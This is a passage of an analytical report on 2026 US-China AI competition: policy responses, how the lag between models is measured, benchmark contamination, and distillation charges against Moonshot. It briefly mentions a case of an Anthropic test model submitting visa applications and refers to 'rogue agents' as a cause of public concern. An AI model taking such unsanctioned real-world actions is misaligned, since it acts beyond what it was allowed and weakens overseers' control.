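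On 29 September Trump met those executives at the White House to address Americans' fears about the technology. He and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force.

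The task force's first weeks fit that origin. Its leaders warned AI companies that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members discussed no new laws or rules.

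Nothing reported so far shows that K3 caused the task force or the voluntary accord, though there is some evidence for a link. Trump's announcement gave the task force the job of making sure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton also put staying ahead first when he explained why the president wanted the group, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). But American dominance was already the aim of the Action Plan a year before K3, and neither man is reported to have mentioned Moonshot or its model. K3 may have made the administration warier of binding rules, which would have pushed it towards a task force and a voluntary accord.

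### Compared with 1958

Most of the American measures against Chinese AI remained threats, and the measures that the government adopted mostly had other causes.

| Measure | Status | Connection with R1 or K3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Published | Part of the competitive mood after R1 |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Executive order signed | None reported |
| Four proposed limits on Chinese models, 2025 | Dropped inside the administration | Aimed at Chinese labs in general; revived after K3 |
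| Sanctions on Chinese developers, July 2026 | Threatened, on condition that the government finds theft | Direct response to K3 and other Chinese models |
| Block on American access to Chinese models, July 2026 | Threatened; unresolved in August | Direct response to K3 and other Chinese models |
| Review of new models before release, August 2026 | Adopted; voluntary and unpublished | Ordered six weeks before K3 |
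| Accord with AI companies, September 2026 | Signed; voluntary, with no penalties | Rogue agents and public fears |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Set up by the president | Followed from the accord |

The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to a new institution, but it is much less substantial than those of 1958. Congress created NASA by law, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency had research programmes to run. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the new task force has no statutory authority and no budget, and that one of its four leaders is investigating two of the companies it is supposed to coordinate with. Among the responses to Sputnik, it most resembles James Killian's appointment as science adviser, which also gave the president advice without creating an agency.

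Ownership may explain part of the difference. The American satellite programme belonged to the government, so when it fell behind, only the government could fix it. Private companies build the American frontier models, and when K3 appeared, two of them already had stronger systems on the way. An official who expected OpenAI or Anthropic to respond to Moonshot within weeks had little reason to ask Congress for a new agency.

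In the year after R1, the United States did nothing on the scale of its 1958 response to Sputnik. The same one-year period for K3 ends in July 2027. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, and it could still recommend something more permanent.

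## How the gap between Chinese and American models is calculated

Estimates of how far the same Chinese model trails the American frontier can differ by a factor of almost four. DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind by the US government's calculation and just over two months behind by another. Analysts first combine each model's test results into one score and then convert the difference between scores into time, and their choices at both steps can change the estimate.

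### Votes on Arena

Arena, the leaderboard where developers first noticed Kimi K3, turns its visitors' votes into a rating for every model. The scale is borrowed from chess, and Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. If models A and B have the ratings R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that A wins a vote against B, leaving ties aside, is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

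Equal ratings give each model half the votes, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

The best-known figure for the American lead comes from these ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the lead at 2.7 percent and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. With this 39-point difference, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 0.556, so voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

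The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464. Arena's formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the scale's zero is arbitrary and the percentage has no fixed meaning, unlike the 39-point gap. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the formula would predict the same votes, but the American lead would become 39 divided by 464, or 8.4 percent. Adding 1,000 points would cut it to 1.6 percent. Stanford HAI published two percentages for the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. Its summary gives 3.3 percent, which is 49 divided by the higher rating, and its main text gives 3.4 percent, which is 49 divided by the lower one.

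The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and wrote that the difference had collapsed. But the older figures are on a different scale, because they come from benchmarks where a score of zero means that a model solved nothing. The gap did shrink a great deal between 2023 and 2026, though not by the amount this comparison implies.

Small leads on Arena are also hard to confirm. If two models were compared only with each other, it would take about 300 votes to distinguish a 56 percent win rate from an even split at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In February 2025, DeepSeek R1 trailed the best American model by 5 points, which means the American model would win 50.7 percent of votes between the two. Confirming that lead would take more than 18,000 votes. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (MUFG Americas, 2026) found that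 the margins between first and tenth place were often statistically insignificant.

### Averages of benchmark scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average. If a model scores s1 to sn on n benchmarks, and the weights w1 to wn add up to one, then:

Index = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … + wn·sn

The makers of the index choose how much each test counts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index. That weighting suits a customer who wants a model for office work or programming, and scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

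The weight an index gives each benchmark can change which model ranks first. In tests by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 averaged 96.3 percent on three sets of maths problems, compared with 93.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 60. An index that weighted maths and PortBench equally would put Opus ahead by 76.8 to 70.2. If maths had 90 percent of the weight, V4 would lead by 91.1 to 90.3.

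A plain average also treats every percentage point alike. A rise from 50 to 52 percent counts as much as a rise from 97 to 99, although the second removes two-thirds of the remaining errors. Scores on many benchmarks are now close to the maximum, so large differences in ability can appear as gaps of a point or two.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams. It estimates how hard each question is as well as how able each student is. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. In its version, the chance that model i solves task j is:

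p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

Here θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty. A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best predict the whole table of successes and failures.

If every model were tested on the same tasks, this version would rank them by the number they solved. Unlike a simple count, it can also compare models tested on different benchmarks, which matters because older models were never run on the newest ones. It also spreads out scores near the maximum.

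The formula is essentially Arena's, with a task in place of the opposing model. CAISI uses a similar scale too, on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800, each plus or minus 28. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving. A gap described as "eight months" can therefore mean a very large difference in performance.

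Scores calculated with item response theory still depend on the weights the evaluator chooses. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Another evaluator could reasonably leave out cybersecurity or give software engineering twice the weight.

The research group Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI works with a model's overall score on each benchmark, and it adds a slope, αb, to the formula:

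expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^−αb(θm − δb))

The difficulty δb is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well if they are near its difficulty, but models far below that level all score near zero and models far above it score near 100 percent.

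Like Arena's ratings, ECI scores have no true zero. Epoch AI's table has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, and these two points define the scale for every other model. A percentage lead on the ECI would be as arbitrary as the 2.7 percent.

Both versions summarise a model's ability in one number. This is a reasonable approximation, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But a Chinese model that was far ahead in one field and ordinary elsewhere would get an ordinary score, even though being ahead in that field could be enough for a demonstrated lead.

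### From points to months

Few officials would know whether a gap of eight ECI points is large, so analysts convert it into time. **Backward lag** is how long ago the leading country's best model was as capable as the follower's best model is now. **Forward lag** is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose that both countries improve at a steady rate, the leader by gL points a year and the follower by gF, and that the gap between them is G points. Then:

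backward lag = G / gL

forward lag = G / gF

In an example where the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 18 points a year while the follower gains 12, the lag can be measured in two ways. The leader reached the follower's current score four months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's current score. The two lags are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed.

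Backward lag also does not include any progress the leader has made since it passed the follower's level. If an American company released a much better model tomorrow, the backward lag of today's best Chinese model would stay the same, while the forward lag would grow. Most published estimates are backward lags because backward lags can be calculated without a forecast. The forward lag is more relevant to an official who wants to know how long an American advantage will last.

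Progress comes in steps because companies release models every few weeks or months. A new Chinese model usually scores somewhere between two American ones, so the lag is shorter when counted from the release of the better American model and longer when counted from the weaker one. A third option is to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

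Scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the type of curve, and a smooth line hides sudden changes, which scaling01 admits could put K3 at a disadvantage. Fitted lines would also be a poor way to detect a Sputnik-style event, because if a Chinese model suddenly jumped ahead, the line through its predecessors would still run well below it.

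### Kimi K3 by each method

K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3 and Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before it, which gives a backward lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Lines fitted to the same index give a lag of 2.9 months, about twice as long.

Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first benchmark results. That falls between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026), which gives a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months when calculated from fitted lines.

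The evidence allows an even wider range than this. The 90 percent confidence interval for K3's score was 153.9 to 158.2. In a later table from Epoch AI, American models first reached the lower figure in December 2025 and the upper one in late April 2026. Uncertainty about the score alone would therefore allow a lag of just under three months to about seven months.

K3's uneven abilities explain why the two indexes disagree. K3 was excellent at coding, which makes up much of Artificial Analysis's index, and weaker at advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The ECI is the better guide to whether China had caught up in general, but K3's score was preliminary and based on few benchmarks.

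scaling01 measured the forward lag against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and their trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The trend line for all Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch.

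The 8.6 months start in April, so more than three had already passed when K3 came out. A rough check gives a similar date. K3 was 5.5 points short of the target, and closing that gap at 13.8 points a year takes just under five months from mid-July.

Longer forecasts are much less reliable. Lines fitted to Artificial Analysis's index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while lines fitted to the ECI never cross. The same analyst produced both forecasts from the same group of companies, so their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either.

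### Other estimates, up to December 2026

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier during those three years was American.

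A second analysis by Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. This comparison is a fair proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier models were closed. The open models were four months behind on average. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of estimates from resampled data. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average gap to six months.

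The choice of benchmarks mattered most for DeepSeek V4. CAISI found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI's tests included some private ones, and V4 did worse on those. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, V4 looked about as good as models that were only two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on the website yaroslavvb, uses Artificial Analysis's index and likewise gives V4 a lag of 2.2 months.

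The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it performed about as well as the six-month-old GPT-5.2, while yaroslavvb puts it 3.4 months behind. The same assessment found a smaller gap in cyber abilities, where GLM-5.2 was similar to a model only four months old.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. This index is meant for comparisons over time, unlike the Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on 4 November 2026. The model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

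Raschka dates a model from the public release of its weights. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and using that date, the lag was only 52 days. The lag in access to a model and the lag in access to its weights are both reasonable measures, but readers can seldom tell from a headline which one was used.

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Backward lag | Source |
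|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Progress Index | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| Best model each day, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI's tests, item response theory | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests, item response theory | about 6 months | CAISI |
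| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months; 2.9 by fitted lines | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 months; 6.1 by fitted lines | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Progress Index | 2.1 months; 3.1 by 3 December | Raschka |

For 2026 models, the estimates of the gap based on Artificial Analysis's data are all below three and a half months, and those based on item response theory are all above four. This difference is larger than any clear change over the year, so a newspaper that quoted an item response theory estimate in April and an Artificial Analysis one in July could report a dramatic Chinese advance that came partly from switching indexes.

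The gap may be narrowing. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its next tests, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found K3.1 Pro level with an Anthropic model from June, which suggests that the gap had held roughly steady since the summer. But Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025, and by slightly more in early 2026.

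### Has a Chinese model held first place?

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard within a year (Air Street Press, *The State of AI 2025*, 2025). State of AI's later page, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, explains that the lab's model must reach number one on a widely followed leaderboard of general ability, not just in one category, and stay there through routine updates.

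K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking fails that test because it was in a single category. When State of AI last updated the page, Chinese models had entered the top five of Arena's overall leaderboard, but none had taken first place and kept it.

DeepSeek R1 is a more doubtful case. Stanford HAI wrote in one passage that DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed" the best American systems on Arena by February 2025. But according to another passage in the same chapter, R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points that month, and the summary mentions only a brief match. Arena's ratings shift as votes come in, so R1 may have been ahead for a few days. A lead that short would not meet State of AI's standard, and hardly any user could have noticed a lead of 5 points or fewer.

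Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came closest to leading Artificial Analysis's broad index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on its release in October 2026, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. It therefore beat the best models from OpenAI and Google, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher.

By 4 December, K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A revision of the index's tests could explain some of the change, but American companies had also released stronger models in the meantime. There is no good evidence that any Chinese model has held first place on a broad leaderboard, though the October result shows that one could if it were released between two American models.

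### Leads with no launch day

All these estimates compare each country's best model. China does better on several other measures, and on some of them it is already ahead.

China is most clearly ahead in open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro about three months ahead. The strongest model a developer can run on private servers is therefore Chinese. Closed American models can do more, however, so this is not a demonstrated Chinese lead in frontier AI.

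Chinese models have less of a price advantage than they did. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article about a Mozilla report, calls them "drastically cheaper" in its headline. But K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Prices per token can also mislead, because some models use more tokens to do the same job. CAISI therefore compared what DeepSeek V4 and the similarly able GPT-5.4 mini cost on tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

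Share of use may matter more than price or ability, since a slightly weaker model that many developers build on can be worth more than a better one that few people can afford. State of AI tracks whether developers outside China are adopting Chinese open models as their default. Adoption is harder to measure than benchmark performance because no company sees all the private use of open-weight models.

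China is far ahead in industrial robots. It accounted for 54 percent of the world's installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), and The Next Web puts its installation rate at nine times that of the United States. Much of this lead reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing, and factory robots do not necessarily use advanced AI. Driverless taxis are a more direct test of AI in the physical world. China's Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week, a rate of more than 23 million a year.

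The measured rate of progress depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. On the ECI, Anthropic improved fastest, at 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, followed by Z.ai at 16, OpenAI at 14 and Moonshot at just under 14. A follower that improves faster will not necessarily overtake the leader. Scaling01 lists several other explanations for faster progress, including distillation, training aimed at well-known benchmarks, and the fact that catching up is easier once someone else has shown what works.

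These are the measures that matter for Huw Roberts's scenario, in which China slowly gains a lead through widespread use of cheap AI. American labs could stay first on every leaderboard during that time, and the evidence of a Chinese lead would be in factory output, export orders and the software that companies in other countries choose to build on.

A lead of this type could be real, important and easy to verify from public statistics, but no single event would mark it. Sputnik gave newspapers a date and senators a reason to demand a special session that week. A market share that rises by a few points a year gives them neither, and yearly figures describe changes that are already months old. Officials who preferred not to act could also cite any measure on which the United States still led.

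## Why a Chinese win on benchmarks can be disputed

First place on a broad benchmark would make a Chinese lead easy to date and report. People could still dispute it, because a score depends on which tests the developer publishes, what it trained the model on, whose answers the model learned from and who grades the tests. Critics raised most of these objections within ten days of Kimi K3's release, and several were valid for K3. The same objections might not hold against a Chinese model that really was ahead.

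### Moonshot's choice of tests

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's launch announcement, gives results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, tied on one and lost on 22. Half of the wins were by one percentage point or less. The biggest win, 42 to 35, was on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs.

K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests, so a reporter could truthfully have written that a Chinese model beat OpenAI's best on most of them, though Moonshot itself did not claim that much.

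A count of wins also depends on which benchmarks are included. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test either vision or agent tasks. None tests cybersecurity or very long documents, and the little mathematics included is in picture problems and general knowledge exams. Other testers soon covered some of these missing areas, and K3 did worse in them. It had a weak result on FrontierMath and scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

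Test conditions also varied between models. An AI agent needs a surrounding program to run commands and edit files. On several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own program, KimiCode, and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards. On PostTrain Bench, whenever Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, so Fable's listed score may partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

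These differences did not always help K3. It scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in KimiCode and 67.3 in a different agent program, and it won SWE Marathon in Anthropic's Claude Code. Moonshot also published results it could have left out. Three of the 35 benchmarks are Moonshot's own, and on one of them, a coding test, K3 scored four points below Fable.

When two models score within about a point of each other, which one leads can depend on who runs the test. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, reported that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 67 percent, higher than Moonshot's own figure, and ranked it first.

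Benchmark selection is a good objection to any claim that K3 was the better model overall, though Moonshot never made that claim. It is a much weaker objection to a single feat, because if a Chinese model did one important thing that no American model could, its losses on other tests would not matter.

### Practice on known tests

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and developers train models on much of the internet. A model that has seen a test's questions and answers may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination. A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar tasks without using the test itself. This is harder to detect and not clearly wrong, since models can learn from such practice as students learn from old exam papers. But in both cases the score can overstate how well the model will handle unfamiliar work.

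If open models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, whose questions they cannot have seen, preparation probably explains some of their success on public ones. Before K3 came out, analysts made this comparison on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, they marked thresholds, usually at every 5 percent of the score, and counted the months from when the first closed model reached each threshold to when the first open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so each counts as a gap of 4.3 months.

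Across about 110 data points of this type, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results since mid-2024 were nearly the same when the analysts counted only Chinese open models.

The private and public benchmarks also cover different subjects, which complicates the comparison. The gap was widest on reasoning tests, and all three of those were private, so open models may have scored lower because of the subject as well as the secrecy. Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores and exaggerated the gap. To protect private questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower a score. Claude Opus 4.7, made by one of the American competitors, did the first screening of data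 points. The analysts overruled it in several cases, each time to include a point it had rejected.

CAISI's tests allow a closer comparison because CAISI ran a public and a private benchmark in the same field. The public one, SWE-Bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in well-known open-source programs. PortBench, the program-rewriting test, is CAISI's own and unpublished.

| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
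|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 73% | 41% | 32 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 87% | 61% | 26 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

The 33-point drop for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is not clear evidence of contamination, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped 32 points. PortBench may simply be a harder test that separates the strongest models from the rest. The result still counts against Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranks between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, since CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. A private test can show that a developer overrated its model without showing that anyone cheated.

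The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro was just as uneven. In about three months, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13 to 67 percent, while the score on CritPt, a physics test, rose only from 23 to 25. Moonshot may have trained hard on the type of task in popular benchmarks, or made the model much better at work that customers pay for. It probably did both, and only testing the model on new tasks of the same type could show how much of the gain carries over.

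American labs also train on tasks that resemble benchmarks, so the objection is about how much a lab does this. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi quotes a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech that training towards benchmarks explained a quarter of K3's unusually large gains, and that better performance on unfamiliar tasks explained only a tenth. These figures are mainly useful as an example of how far an informed sceptic could discount a score without calling it false.

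### The charge that Moonshot copied Claude

Someone who accepts all of K3's scores can still argue that Moonshot did not earn them. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to Chiacu of Reuters. CyberScoop quotes the post as also claiming that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which switched between access methods to avoid detection.

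Some of the evidence cited for the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable is older than Fable. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. Fable came out in June, so the alleged exchanges were with earlier Claude models. They make it more believable that Moonshot would distil Fable, but do not show that it did.

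K3's behaviour is more direct evidence. One user found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten and that its wording was suspiciously close to Claude's. Another tester, Jan Betley, reported that K3 and Claude share an unusual bias, with both rating an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic. Ji and Pedone note that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, also sometimes called itself Claude.

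These signs suggest that K3's training data included text from Claude, but they do not show how it got there. People post many of Claude's answers online, and a developer that collects web pages will pick some of them up. A shared bias about Anthropic would be harder to acquire that way, though not impossible. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the White House. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he said it was too early to tell whether anyone had distilled recent Chinese models from OpenAI's models.

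The Decoder argues that K3's weak cyber results are evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on those answers would learn little about it, and K3 was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. The pattern fits distillation, but it also fits a company that had not yet put much effort into cyber skills. By October, K3.1 Pro had raised Moonshot's score on another cyber test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, from 58 to 95 percent. That improvement is very unlikely to have come from Claude's answers, since Claude's safeguards block such requests.

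China's commerce ministry answered the accusations on Monday 27 July. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry says the accusations lack evidence and legal backing and ignore how soon the Chinese models appeared after the American ones. It adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, so the complaint is a double standard.

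The timing is some evidence against the charge. Only 37 days separated the releases of Fable and K3, which is very little time to build a model of K3's size from another model's answers. But it would have been enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, and the charge would be true even if that was all K3's developers did.

The countercharge also has some truth. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build one of its products. But Moonshot had released K2.5 as an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic says that the Chinese labs reached Claude through fake accounts. Kratsios and Anthropic both accept that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic objects to competitors using it to get another lab's abilities in "a fraction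 of the time" (Fortune, 2026). The two governments are really arguing about permission and concealment, which benchmark results cannot settle.

### Why copying explains K3 better than it would explain a lead

The charge of copying changes what a Chinese success implies about the United States. If Moonshot built K3 on its own, the result suggests that American labs are losing their advantage, but if it copied Claude, the same result is a sign of how good Claude is. Axios made this point the day after the release, writing that K3 might "itself reflect the power of U.S. technology". Americans would then see the result as a product of theft and have no reason to think they had fallen behind.

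Distillation cannot fully account for K3, though. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the Chinese campaigns were theft but replaced only part of the training process. A company still needs chips, data and engineers for the rest. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance.

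Distillation would explain even less about a model that was better than its source. A student that only imitates a teacher's answers will also learn the teacher's mistakes, and should end up slightly worse. There are ways round this limit. The developer can ask the teacher the same question many times, check the answers and train only on the correct ones. If the teacher solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in n tries is:

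P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. A student model trained on those checked answers could solve on its first try many tasks that its teacher usually fails. A developer can also train a model on several teachers with different strengths, or use a stronger model only to grade its own model's work, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation. So K3's 12 wins over Fable do not prove that Moonshot built K3 without Fable's help.

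If p is zero, however, the formula gives zero for any number of tries. In a demonstrated lead, p is zero because no American model can do the task, so none can supply examples of it. Critics could still say that the Chinese developer had learned the basics from Claude or trained on American chips. That might be true, and it might matter in a trade dispute, but the United States would still lack the ability.

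### Whether CAISI is a neutral judge

Beijing can also object that most official estimates of the gap come from one of the competitors, because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's July 2026 results on K3 to declare American dominance in AI. CAISI (2025), a short report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, includes a political measure alongside its maths and software scores. This "CCP alignment score" measures how often a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Some buyers may want to know this, but it has no bearing on how capable the model is.

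Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, a test on which Chinese models do especially badly. CAISI also limits how many tokens a model may use on agent tasks, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its token limits, instructions and agent software. GLM-5.2's maths scores were also 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

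CAISI used the prompt and reported the difference, which also counts in its defence. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI writes that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by their results. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, after first reproducing the models' published scores on a science exam to check its set-up. It also reported results that favoured the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on two of three sets of maths problems, and CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

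The gap also appears when the questions are public. On CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. Chinese researchers can download GLM-5.2 and check its score, but they cannot check GPT-5.5's score in the same way, because CAISI tested a non-public version with some safeguards switched off.

DeepSeek's own estimate is perhaps the best evidence that the US government's CAISI was right to rank V4 behind the best models. According to CFR, DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at about three to six months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight.

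In all these assessments CAISI found the American models ahead, a result that also suited the US government. If a Chinese model came first in CAISI's own tests and CAISI published the result, few Americans could dismiss it as propaganda, and it would probably carry more weight in Washington than leaderboard rankings.

### A test that would be hard to reject

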